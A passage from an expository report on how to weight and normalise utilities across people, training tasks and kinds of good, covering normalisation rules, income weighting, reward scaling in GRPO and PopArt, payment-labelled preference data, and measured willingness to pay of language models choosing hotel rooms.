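| Zero-one | Best minus worst | $100 | $10 | 10 | B |
| Mean-max | Best minus average | $53.33 | $4 | 13.3 | B |
| Mean-min | Average minus worst | $46.67 | $6 | 7.8 | B |
| Variance | Standard deviation | $41.10 | $4.32 | 9.5 | B |

The last four rules agree here because their values of *w* all lie between 7.5 and 20, although mean-min's is barely inside that range. None of them uses information about income. They weight Ben's dollars more heavily only because he offers fewer.

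In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019), Armstrong interprets most of these rules as prices for control over the decision. Under zero-one, your unit is the most you would pay to take over the decision from a nemesis who would choose the worst outcome for you. Ann would pay $100 to stop the nemesis choosing C, and Ben would pay $10 to stop the nemesis choosing A. Under mean-max, you pay to take over from a random draw, which is worth $53.33 to Ann and $4 to Ben. Under mean-min, you pay to have a random draw replace the nemesis.

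In Armstrong's scheme, someone gains control by giving up utility rather than dollars, which means accepting something unpleasant elsewhere. The anchor in each case is a change in who decides, and the rule assumes that this change is worth the same to everyone. Variance normalisation depends on squared utilities, so it doesn't fit the scheme.

### The case for variance

Sen questioned whether zero-one was any fairer than its rivals. Setting the worst option to 0 and the sum of all the options to 1 also treats everyone alike, and it is equivalent to mean-min when everyone has the same number of options. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord looked for a reason to choose one rule. They wrote mainly about a person unsure which moral theory is true, but the mathematics is the same for theories and people. Their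 test is "equal say", the idea that two theories held with equal confidence should have equal influence on decisions.

Mean-max and mean-min fail the test because they treat people with mirror-image preferences differently. Suppose one person finds nearly every option good and a few terrible, while another finds nearly every option bad and a few wonderful. The first person's average is close to their best option, so mean-max divides by a small gap and inflates their utilities. Mean-min does the same for the second person, whose average is close to their worst option.

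Zero-one treats mirror images alike but ignores everything between the extremes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe Sophie, who has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in a theory that forbids lying absolutely. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. Under zero-one, the lie is as bad on the second theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is on the first, so her 1% confidence in the second theory outweighs her family's lives. Variance normalisation reduces this effect because it scales down theories with a large variance, such as one that sorts every option into two distant groups.

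They also give two formal arguments. In the first, each utility function is a point in space with one coordinate per option, so Ann is at (100, 40, 0) and Ben is at (0, 8, 10). Someone who is indifferent to all the options has equal coordinates and no influence on the choice. A person's say is therefore the distance to the nearest point of indifference,

√[(*u*₁ − *m*)² + (*u*₂ − *m*)² + (*u*₃ − *m*)²],

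where *m* is the average of the three utilities. This comes to 71.2 for Ann and 7.5 for Ben. For a fixed number of options, the distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distances mean equal variances. The argument depends on how we measure distance, however. If distance is the largest gap in any one coordinate, the same reasoning supports zero-one. If it is the sum of the gaps, it supports equalising the average distance from the median option.

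The second argument comes from voting theory. A voter's power is the chance that one more vote changes the result. Equalising that chance leads to a rule based on the average difference between pairs of options. But winning matters more when more is at stake, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues instead equalise the expected benefit of a little extra influence, measured on the same scale that the agent uses to decide. They prove that only variance normalisation achieves this. They tentatively prefer it because it is the only rule that both arguments can support.

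Equal say is a principle of fairness, and it can conflict with need. If Ann would mildly enjoy job A and Ben is in pain that only job C would relieve, giving them equal say understates Ben's claim. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether a normalisation rule reveals how utilities compare, corrects for excessive influence or simply makes a decision possible.

### Extra options and false reports

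All the results in the table depend on which options the agent lists. Suppose it adds job D, painting Ann's office a colour that she would pay $900 to avoid and that Ben doesn't care about. Nobody wants D, so it would never be chosen, but listing it stretches Ann's range from $100 to $1,000. Her preference for A over C shrinks to a tenth of her scale. Under both zero-one and variance normalisation, the agent then switches from B to C, which gives Ann nothing.

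With only two options, the normalisation rules can lose all information about how strongly each person prefers one to the other. If A and B are the only jobs, and Ann gains $60 from A while Ben gains $8 from B, all four rules give a tie, and they would do so even if Ann gained a million dollars.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend scaling each function once, across all the decisions that might arise, so that some decisions can matter more to one person than to another. They also prove that rescaling within each decision can produce a cycle, in which the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A when it faces them in pairs. Scaling once avoids this but is much harder, because the designers need to know how the current options compare with every other option the agent might face.

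Armstrong, who worked with them on the problem, is less convinced by variance. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison* he points out that it changes when the agent lists the same option twice, while zero-one doesn't. Mean-max has the same weakness, which can change the result for Ann and Ben. If A appears twice, the implied *w* falls from 13.3 to 7.3, and the agent chooses A instead of B.

Armstrong's larger worry is that variance depends on details nobody cares about. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and Ann has a stake only in what the agent does when it rains. The agent then starts considering plans that treat rainy days differently depending on whether the day's work order is in blue or black ink. Some of these new plans are good for Ann with one ink and bad with the other, so her utilities bunch closer to their average. Her standard deviation falls by about 29%, and after rescaling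 she has about 41% more influence on the agent's choice. (The figures are this report's own illustration of Armstrong's objection.) Zero-one is unaffected because Ann's best and worst plans stay the same. Armstrong calls zero-one the dumbest of the rules but finds that it has the best formal properties.

People also have a reason to misreport. If the agent adds up stated dollars without collecting them, Ben can claim that C is worth $1,000 to him. Normalisation removes the benefit of exaggerating every value by the same factor, but people can still gain by changing the relative gaps between options. Under zero-one normalisation, if Ann pretends that B is worth nothing to her, the totals become 1 for A, 0.8 for B and 1 for C. If the agent breaks the tie with a coin toss, she gets $50 on average instead of the $40 she would get from B, and Ben's average falls from $8 to $5.

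Armstrong notes that no rule can entirely prevent people from lying about their utilities unless it makes one person a dictator or accepts outcomes when another would be better for everyone. He reports that Cotton-Barratt found that variance normalisation resists lying in some circumstances, when the liar doesn't know the other utilities. Charging people for their influence would give them a reason to be honest, as real payments do in the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, but it would again set Ben's $10 against Ann's $100.

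One of Armstrong's readers suggested making a dollar worth the same under every theory, which would avoid giving so much weight to remote possibilities. Applied to people, this is the raw-money rule, whose weakness is that a dollar is worth more to some people than to others.

### Weighting dollars by income

Governments that adjust for this usually base *w* on income. The standard formula assumes that the marginal utility of money falls as a power of income *M*, in proportion to 1/*M*^η, where the exponent η (eta) sets how fast it falls. A dollar to Ben then has

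*w* = (Ann's income / Ben's income)^η

times the utility of a dollar to Ann. An exponent of 0 gives raw money, and an exponent of 1 corresponds to logarithmic utility.

Suppose Ann's income is five times Ben's. With logarithmic utility, *w* is 5, and the totals for A, B and C are 100, 80 and 50. The agent still picks A. With an exponent of 1.3, *w* is about 8.1, the totals are 100, 105 and 81, and the agent picks B. The agent switches from A to B at an exponent of about 1.25.

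The best-known estimates fall on both sides of that point. Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell (2008) used six surveys covering more than 50 countries to estimate how reported happiness rises with income. Their estimates of the exponent ranged from 1.19 to 1.34, and the combined estimate was 1.26. Allowing for the possibility that people report happiness on a curved scale lowered the combined estimate to 1.24. B comes out ahead by about a dollar at 1.26, and A does by about the same amount at 1.24.

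These surveys don't resolve Robbins's objection, because the estimates rely on the assumption that rich and poor people who give the same answer are equally happy. If poorer people used the scale differently, that difference would bias the exponent. The formula also treats everyone with the same income alike, although a dollar may do more for someone who is ill or has children to support.

Under the UK's HM Treasury guidance, analysts can multiply a group's costs and benefits by the ratio of median income to the group's income, raised to the power of 1.3. A pound to someone on half the median income then counts about 2.5 times as much as a pound to someone on the median income. Analysts also show the unweighted result. HM Treasury used a logarithmic curve, which has an exponent of 1, to derive its upper value for a point of life satisfaction, so an agent given both official curves could choose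 either A or B.

American practice has changed more often. In 2023 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets the rules for federal cost-benefit analysis, allowed agencies to use income weights and suggested an exponent of 1.4. In January 2025 the president ordered the office to restore its 2003 guidance, under which agencies describe who gains and who loses but add up unweighted dollars.

An unweighted total is not neutral between people, because it relies on an assumption about their wellbeing. Greaves and Lederman observe that tests of this kind implicitly compare people by assuming that another dollar adds the same wellbeing whatever someone's wealth. Official values for safety introduce a different comparison. The US Department of Transportation applies the same value of a statistical life to rich and poor people. If Ben would pay only a fifth as much as Ann to avoid the same small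 risk, using one value for both gives his dollars five times the weight of hers. An agent that combined this value with unweighted prices for everything else would give Ben's dollars more weight when they bought safety than when they bought anything else.

Weights matter most when people can't pay each other. If the agent does A and Ann pays Ben $20, she ends up $80 better off and he ends up $20 better off, so both prefer this to B or C. An agent that picks A because Ann *could* pay Ben, without checking that she does, may leave Ben with nothing.

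### Averaging everyone's scores

Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, faced the same problem on a much larger scale. He designed an AI system that would learn a detailed model of human society and use it to simulate how each person would judge possible futures. Each simulated person gives a future a score between 0 and 1, and the system acts to make the average score across everyone as high as possible.

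Hibbard admits that there is no rigorous basis for adding these numbers. He argues that the alternative is worse, since a powerful system that served only one person's values would make that person a dictator. He compares the limits of 0 and 1 to "one person, one vote", because nobody can add more than 1 to the sum. Averaging over many people should also smooth out inconsistencies in individual scores.

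The limits cap each person's influence but don't equalise it. Under the zero-one rule, everyone's scores have to span the whole scale, but Hibbard's people can use as little of it as they like. Suppose Ann gives the three jobs 1, 0.4 and 0, while Ben, who uses more moderate language, gives them 0.5, 0.58 and 0.6. Ben's scores are still spaced in proportion to his dollar values, but the averages are now 0.75, 0.49 and 0.3, so the agent picks A. If Ben had used the whole scale, it would have picked B. Asking a simulation of Ben makes it harder for him to exaggerate at the moment of scoring, but an accurate simulation would reproduce his moderate language.

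Hibbard also wanted the system to give people with low scores extra help. He considered maximising the lowest score, in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls, but thought it politically unrealistic to help only the least contented. That approach would also let one inconsolable person determine everything the system did. His compromise passes each score through a curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens, so raising a low score adds more to the average than raising a high one by the same amount.

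An income weight converts dollars into utility. Hibbard's curve is applied after that conversion and gives priority to worse-off people, so his system needs to compare people's levels of utility as well as their differences. If Ben's scores all rise by 0.2 because he is cheerful by temperament, a plain average leads to the same choice as before, but the curved one gives him less priority. Hibbard also assigns a score of 0 to anyone the model predicts will be dead, because leaving dead people out of the average could reward the system for letting discontented people die. If someone scores a life of severe pain at 0, the system therefore gains nothing by keeping that person alive unless it can also make their life better.

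## Comparing value between tasks and kinds of good

An agent that serves only Ann still has to compare value between tasks. Suppose her employer trains a language model to proofread letters, answer health questions and order stationery. One network does all three jobs, so a training step that improves its health answers may make its proofreading worse. Whether that is worth accepting depends on the size of each change, measured in the same unit. (Figures for the office are again illustrative.)

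Trade-offs like this happen in ordinary training. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) followed 100 test examples through a standard training run. The average error fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher error than they started with. Nothing in the training data showed whether those losses were worth accepting.

### How win rates become scores

Developers often train chatbots on comparisons. A labeler sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model converts these picks into scores by inverting the formula from the rustproofing experiment. If people choose response B over response A with probability *p*, B's score is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) higher than A's, so a response chosen 99% of the time scores 4.6 higher than the other.

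Whitfill and Slocum point out that this measures how reliably people prefer B, not how much better B is. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and accurate health information to dangerously wrong advice. If the better response wins 99% of the time in both cases, it leads by 4.6 in both, and training counts the two as equal improvements. The health improvement can even count for less than the spelling fix. If the medical error is hard to spot and only 60% of labelers choose the accurate answer, its lead is 0.4, less than a tenth of the spelling fix's.

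The rustproofing experiment included prices, so its scores could be converted to dollars, but ordinary chatbot comparisons don't include prices. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of responses, which is too few to estimate a win rate, so the scores depend on how the model generalises from other pairs.

### What comparisons leave out

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the best model from data that record only which of two responses to a prompt is better. In their example, model B gives the better response to two of three prompts, and each improvement is worth 0.2. Model A gives the better response to the third by fixing a medical error, an improvement worth 100. Counting wins favours B, although A is far better overall.

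The proof uses only two models and two prompts. Model 1 is better on the first prompt and model 2 is better on the second. Two developers agree on which model is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so one prefers model 1 overall and the other prefers model 2. Their labels are identical, so a training method must return the same model to both, and one of them gets the model they like less.

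This rules out a guarantee of success, but a method could still succeed in most cases. It also applies only to comparisons within a prompt. A labeler could instead choose between fixing the spelling in one prompt's answer and fixing the medical error in another's. That choice is still ordinal, but it shows which fix matters more. Choices between gambles could show how much more, as they did for the traveller comparing Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. Whitfill and Slocum mention such choices as a possible way to collect this data in future.

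A companion result shows that two scoring rules represent the same preferences over models only if one is a positive multiple of the other, plus a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt. Each prompt can therefore have its own zero, but all prompts must use the same unit.

### Paying for a better answer

To find that unit, Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers for the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, judged more than 25,000 pairs of responses. The pairs came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic published. The labelers reported informally that naming an amount added roughly 6 to 10% to the time per pair.

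A randomly chosen high label, 6.34, was for a complete answer about data structures when the alternative was only a spreadsheet error message. A randomly chosen low label, 0.13, was for the more formal of two accurate answers about the nuclear family.

The training method changes in one place. Instead of fitting win probabilities, it chooses scores *r* that minimise the sum of

(*r*_better − *r*_worse − *w*)²,

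where *w* is the stated payment. Whitfill and Slocum applied this to direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model directly on labelled pairs, and called the result cardinal DPO, or CDPO.

On pairs held out from training, CDPO's squared error in predicting payments was 55.92% lower than DPO's, so the payments contain information that DPO doesn't recover from the comparisons. But because DPO was never trained to predict payments, this result doesn't show that the payments match what the answers are worth. Whitfill and Slocum also observe that the payments don't follow the logistic distribution they expect from Bradley-Terry. That is weaker evidence, because the model's logistic curve describes randomness in repeated choices, not how values vary across pairs.

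The most direct test used two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for labelers to judge each model as a whole. In 401 trials, CDPO favoured the labeler's preferred model 90% of the time. DPO did so 83% of the time, so comparisons alone were enough in most cases. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right in 92% and DPO in 33%, with ties counted as right for both. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several designs and expanded this one after promising results, so the gap may somewhat overstate CDPO's advantage.

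A simulation avoided the difficulty of measuring payments by taking exact values from an existing scoring model. In the simulation, CDPO scored 50% higher than DPO on average, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. The results with real payments were more mixed.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
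| Same, weighted by importance as rated by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO lost accuracy on style and gained some on substance, as intended. But both methods ranked responses only slightly better than chance. The relative gain of about 55% on Arena-Hard amounts to only two more wins per hundred. Scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed. The benefit also depended on a setting that limits how far training can move the model. With a looser limit, CDPO ranked 65% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for DPO, but with a tighter limit both ranked 34% correctly.

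### Whether the payments share a unit

Labelers said what they would pay, but none of them paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence that real and hypothetical payments are not very different on average, but the exchange rates between prompts would still be wrong if labelers exaggerated more for medical answers than for spelling. Labelers also had to imagine having a stake in other people's questions, and someone who isn't ill may name a low price for good medical advice.

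The theory assumes that utility is linear in money, so that a $90 improvement is worth ninety $1 improvements. This is reasonable for small sums but not for sums that would use up most of a budget. Suppose a labeler with $100 and logarithmic utility would pay up to $1 for a spelling fix and up to $90 for a medical one. Paying $1 lowers her utility by ln(100/99), or about 0.01, and paying $90 lowers it by ln(100/10), or about 2.3. The medical fix is therefore worth about 229 spelling fixes to her. The linear assumption understates the value of serious improvements in particular, because nobody can offer more than they have.

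Dividing each labeler's payments by their standard deviation, the rule that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues considered for comparing people, creates a more basic problem. Whitfill and Slocum justify the division by their result that multiplying every score by the same constant changes nothing. But the division uses a different constant for each of the five labelers, and each training pair had only one labeler. Suppose one labeler sees mostly health questions and her payments have a standard deviation of $20, while another sees mostly spelling corrections and his have a standard deviation of 20 cents. After the division, a $20 medical fix and a 20-cent spelling fix both count as 1, even though the payments were meant to distinguish them.

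Assigning pairs at random would reduce this risk, since differences in spread would then mostly reflect the labelers and not their questions. Giving every labeler some of the same pairs would help more, because those pairs could serve as anchors. Whitfill and Slocum gave labelers a small shared set, but used it to check agreement, which was about 67%.

The division also removes the dollar unit. Some of the labels were never in dollars, because labelers gave them relative to a reference improvement set at 1. A model trained on the result may learn that a medical fix matters more than a spelling fix, but its scores can't show whether either is worth the electricity needed to produce it.

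### Exchange rates hidden in game scores

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, has a similar problem. An agent that learns several tasks at once makes larger adjustments for tasks with larger rewards, even if the tasks are equally important. Engineers rescale the rewards to prevent this, and each rescaling sets how much a reward in one task counts relative to a reward in another.

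Early systems for playing Atari video games clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where eating a ghost can earn 1,600 points, which clipping reduced to 1. The agent learned to collect frequent rewards instead of large ones, which sometimes changed how it played. The paper's alternative, Pop-Art, keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the returns the agent is learning to predict. It subtracts the mean from the returns, divides by the standard deviation, and adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions stay the same in the original units.

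Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, trained one agent on 57 games and normalized returns using a separate mean and standard deviation for each game. They scaled scores so that random play was 0% and human play was 100%. With clipped rewards, the median score was 60% without Pop-Art and 111% with it. With the original rewards, the median was 0.3% without Pop-Art, because the games with large scores dominated the agent's learning, and 107% with it.

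Under this rule, a standard deviation of return has the same influence on learning in every game. That suits Atari, where points have no value outside the game and the aim is to learn every game, but it suits real goods less well. Suppose an office agent's returns have a standard deviation of 10 cents from making clips and $50 from checking fire exits. After rescaling, 10 cents' worth of clips affects training as much as $50 worth of safety. This does no harm if the network can learn both tasks perfectly, but it matters when they compete for limited capacity. The exchange rate between tasks also drifts during training, because the spread of returns changes as the agent improves.

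### The weight of a hard question

Language models that learn to reason often train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and a checker gives each answer a reward, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer's advantage, which controls how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

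Suppose the model answers two questions eight times each. It gets four answers right on the first question, so the standard deviation is 0.5 and each right answer has an advantage of 1. It gets only one right on the second, harder question, so the standard deviation is 0.33 and the right answer has an advantage of 2.6. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect a question-level difficulty bias, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO, drops this division. It also drops a division by answer length that penalized long wrong answers less per word.

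Only the rarer answers to very easy and very hard questions get larger advantages than answers to evenly split ones, so *What Broke & Why* (2026) overstates the bias when it describes these questions in general as getting larger advantages. The seven wrong answers to the hard question each have an advantage of only −0.38, and the average size over all eight answers is 0.66, compared with 1 for the evenly split question.

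*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the training update is exactly a contrast between the right and wrong answers, multiplied by the group's standard deviation in GRPO and by its square in Dr. GRPO. For the even question and the hard question here, the multipliers are 0.5 and 0.33 in GRPO, and 0.25 and 0.11 in Dr. GRPO. Both methods give the hard question the smaller multiplier, but its share of the total is larger in GRPO.

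Their analysis also shows what GRPO trades against what. If *p* is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, then for large groups GRPO values a small gain in *p* in proportion to

1 / √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

One percentage point of accuracy is worth 2.3 times as much on a question that the model gets right 5% of the time as on one that it gets right half the time. For groups of eight, the ratio is only about 1.3, because two thirds of the groups on the harder question contain no right answer and the model learns nothing from them. Both ratios follow from Bay and Yearick's formulas but do not appear in their paper. In Dr. GRPO, a percentage point has the same value on every question.

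*DisCO* (2025) argues that Dr. GRPO still has a difficulty bias because it weights each question by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's success rate on that question. This weight is small when *p* is close to 0 or 1. The disagreement is partly about whether to measure bias by the value given to each percentage point of success or by the size of the updates. Dr. GRPO values every percentage point equally, but the same change in the model's parameters moves *p* less at the extremes, so very easy and very hard questions still get small updates.

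On Big-Math, a dataset of 215,608 problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that the division raises the share of learning devoted to extreme problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a developer who needs a model to solve problems it can't yet solve may want the higher weight. In Bay and Yearick's simulated training run, GRPO improved performance on the hardest problems while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. Without a value for solving each problem, no weighting is neutral.

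Both methods leave another distortion in place. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that training tends to undervalue right answers to hard questions, because it learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. At a 5% success rate, groups of eight that contain a right answer have an average success rate of about 15% (this report's calculation). Success therefore looks more common than it is, so a right answer gets too little credit. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of this error but doesn't remove it.

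### Several rewards at once

The exchange rate is easier to see when one answer earns several rewards. Suppose a designer gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.01 for a short one, so that correctness is worth 100 times as much as brevity. If two answers are equally short and one is correct, GRPO's division turns the 1-point gap into advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If both answers are wrong and one is short, the 0.01-point gap produces the same advantages, so brevity has as much influence as correctness. *EFRame* (2025) warns of this effect, in which training rewards wrong answers merely for being shorter.

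*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a related loss of information. If two goals are worth a point each, GRPO gives two answers the same pair of advantages whether the better one meets one more goal than the other or two more. GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them, so the advantages are twice as large when the difference is two goals. The designer's weights then multiply the normalised rewards, so the 0.01 for brevity would stay small relative to correctness. In a test with a small model that had to call software tools correctly and in a set format, GDPO improved both rewards, while dropping the division improved correctness but not format.

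*Two is better than one* (2026) tested separate normalisation with different rewards and also found that it worked better. Accuracy stayed near its peak, whereas adding the rewards before normalising made it peak early and decline. The paper attributes this to removing an implicit reweighting, so that the chosen weights controlled the mix.

Even so, each weight sets the value of one standard deviation of a good within a group of answers, not the value of one unit of it. If response times differ by about a second on one question and a minute on another, the same weight makes a second worth 60 times as much on the first question. To keep a second's value constant, a designer would have to convert every reward to a common unit and then divide the whole batch by a single number.

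Liu and colleagues report that weights can also fail when one goal is much easier than the others, because the model may concentrate on that goal whatever the weights. They recommend making the easier reward conditional on the harder one, so that brevity earns nothing until correctness reaches a threshold. This replaces the exchange rate with a priority rule.

### Goods that may share no scale

Some philosophers argue that certain goods have no right exchange rate between them. Suppose a company can either keep an old garden or build a nursery for its staff's children, and after careful thought the staff judge neither option better. If the options were equal, adding $100 to the nursery's budget would make it the better choice. If the staff still think that neither is better, the original options were not equal. No utility function can then represent the staff's view, because it gives each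 option a single number, and for any two numbers either one is larger or they are the same.

Joseph Raz used this kind of test in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) to argue that some options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), accepted the test but thought such options can still be compared. Mozart is clearly a greater artist than a very bad sculptor. If the sculptor improved in small steps until he was as good as Michelangelo, it would be strange if one of those steps made him impossible to compare with Mozart. Chang concluded that Mozart and Michelangelo are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

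A more conservative explanation is that the staff don't know the exchange rate, and a $100 change is too small to overcome their uncertainty. Another is that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, so no fact settles which option is better. Broome has defended a view of this kind. If the staff are merely ignorant of the rate, more evidence could in principle supply it, but under the other explanations a single number would be falsely precise.

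The dispute affects the mathematics of calibration because Whitfill and Slocum's guarantee for payment data assumes complete preferences, which means that for any two models the developer either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Incommensurability and parity both violate this assumption. A labeler asked for a payment will still give a number, but it may depend on how the question is asked rather than on a settled view.

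An agent can act sensibly without an exact rate. Suppose the nursery is worth $100,000, and reasonable people value the garden at anywhere from $50,000 to $200,000. The agent can rank the two only if every rate in that range gives the same ranking. If the nursery were worth $100 more, the agent still couldn't rank them, but if it were worth $150,000 more, it would rank above the garden at every rate. When the rates give different rankings, the agent can ask the staff.

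If such an agent treats every unranked swap as acceptable, it could trade the nursery plus $100 for the garden, then trade the garden for the nursery alone, and so lose $100. It can avoid this by remembering what it has given up and never accepting anything worse than that.

### Refusing to name a price

People sometimes object to the exchange itself. Raz observed that many people would be indignant if a stranger offered them money to leave their spouse for a month, yet might accept a better-paid job that kept them away for as long. Their refusal may show that putting companionship up for sale is incompatible with the relationship. It doesn't show that a month together has unlimited value. An agent that inferred a price from the job and then offered that amount for a month apart would be misreading the person's choice to take the job.

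Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied such reactions in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000). Participants read about a hospital administrator who had to choose between paying for a child's life-saving operation and spending the money on other hospital needs. They judged him more harshly if he deliberated for a long time, even when he chose to save the child. When the choice was between the lives of two children, they approved of long deliberation. People were evidently objecting to comparing a life with money, not just to the outcome.

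Surveys of willingness to pay meet the same resistance. Some people refuse to put a price on a species or a landscape, or answer zero in protest, and analysts often exclude these responses. The average then leaves out people who may care a great deal about the good. Recording the zeros as real values would be worse, since an agent would learn that those people don't care about the good at all.

Recording a refusal as an infinite value would also be a mistake. An agent that gave human safety infinite value would spend the whole office budget on removing a one-in-a-billion risk. If two goods both had infinite value, the agent could not choose between them. A fixed rule often represents a refusal better. For example, designers can forbid the agent to sell staff medical records at any price without requiring it to maximise their secrecy. They can also build limited priorities with thresholds,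 as in the conditional rewards for correctness and brevity, but choosing the threshold still involves a trade-off.

In *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, Qian (2026) accepts that the values of agents with different goals can't be compared cardinally. To coordinate them without that comparison, he proposes that they trade a shared resource until its marginal value is equal for all of them. In his model, an agent with total goal weight *K* and budget *E* has a marginal value of *K*/*E*. In an example constructed for this report, two agents with a weight of 1 each would split 100 units of computing time equally. Multiplying all of one agent's weights by ten would leave its preferences unchanged but give it about 91 of the 100 units. The rule therefore depends on the arbitrary size of each agent's utility unit, so it still requires comparing values between agents.

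Henry and colleagues suggest that HALO may help with incommensurability because it compares the pleasure from different actions over short and long periods. But adding up the results assumes that every pleasure can be measured in hedons, and the objection is that not every pleasure can be.

Henry and colleagues also offer a fallback for emotions that can't be compared directly, such as anxiety and satisfaction. The agent would model each emotion separately and obey the lowest limit. If satisfaction allowed 12 clips and anxiety allowed eight, it would stop at eight. This needs no exchange rate, but it can set only a maximum, and it doesn't help the agent choose between making clips and refilling the printer. It could also block worthwhile actions: if fire drills only ever raised anxiety, their limit on that scale would be zero, and the agent would never hold one, however many lives it might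 save. They have not tested either proposal.

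## What language models are willing to pay, compared with people

People who ask a language model to book a hotel room rarely say how much a sea view is worth to them. The model still has to weigh the view against the price, so it applies an exchange rate between the two that nobody chose. Researchers can estimate such rates with the discrete choice method from the rustproofing example, giving the choices to the model instead of the office managers.

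### Six hotel extras

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gave 240 choices between two rooms in a Hong Kong hotel to three models: GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, both from 2024, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from early 2026. The rooms cost from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night (about US$210 to US$420) and differed in six extras. Each prompt described a user who relies on the assistant for every decision, and the model answered only A or B. The design follows a 2014 survey in which Lorenzo Masiero and colleagues gave similar choices to 808 guests of a Hong Kong hotel, so the models' values for the extras can be compared with people's.

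For Gemini, the fitted weights are 3.09 for a harbour view and −13.25 for price. We can't compare them directly, because Reusens and colleagues rescaled every attribute so that one unit is one standard deviation. Half the rooms have the view (coded 1) and half don't (coded 0), which gives a standard deviation of 0.5. The five prices are HK$400 apart and equally common, which gives 400 × √2, or about HK$566. (Both standard deviations follow from the design but do not appear in the paper.) As with rustproofing, dividing the first weight by the second (without its minus sign) gives willingness to pay:

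(3.09/0.5) / (13.25/566) ≈ HK$264.

The surveyed guests would pay HK$771. The table lists the other values, in Hong Kong dollars a night, next to what the hotel charged at the time. The hotel's charges come from Revenue Hub's *PolyU Study Finds Room Attribute Preferences Key to Hotel Profit Maximisation*. Values above the hotel's charge are in bold.

| Extra | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Guests | Hotel's charge |
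|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | **511** | 116 | 264 | **771** | 400 |
| Club access | **1,874** | **1,349** | 849 | 437 | 980 |
| Free cancellation | **1,616** | 712 | 439 | 122 | 960 |
| Alcohol in the minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 | – |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 | – |
| One floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 | – |

At the hotel's charges, the average guest would buy only the view. Llama would buy all three priced extras, GPT-4o would buy only the club, and Gemini would buy none. Llama's choices would cost the average guest HK$1,010 a night more than they are worth to them. This somewhat overstates the loss, because the club's charge covers facilities that the survey left out. Adjusting the guests' 2014 values for inflation raises them by about 18% but doesn't change any of these decisions.

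For the three extras with a charge, the models' values are closer to the charge than to the guests' value in eight of nine cases. Reusens and colleagues do not make this comparison. The models may have learned more from advertised prices than from what people would pay, although three extras at one hotel are too few to tell. If so, their values have the same flaw as the shop-price anchor, which equated a paperclip's price with its value.

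### Checks on the estimates

Reusens and colleagues also tried four smaller models and got no usable values from them. Llama 3.2 3B always picked the first room, so its choices gave no information about what it would pay. Neither the view nor the price affected its choice, which left both weights in the ratio close to zero. In other cases the price weight was positive, as if the model preferred to pay more, so dividing by it made every desirable extra look like something the model would pay to avoid.

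The larger models also favoured one position, though less strongly. When Reusens and colleagues swapped the two rooms in every choice, Llama's value for the view fell from HK$511 to HK$193, so it would no longer buy the view. GPT-4o's value rose from HK$116 to HK$365, while Gemini's changed little, from HK$264 to HK$241. The values for the club and free cancellation stayed high in all three models.

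Rewording the room descriptions in three ways had little effect on Gemini's values, more on GPT-4o's and the most on Llama's, some of which became negative. Quoting prices in US dollars gave broadly similar results, although GPT-4o's value for the club became more extreme. Repeating the choices with more randomness in the answers also had little effect on average.

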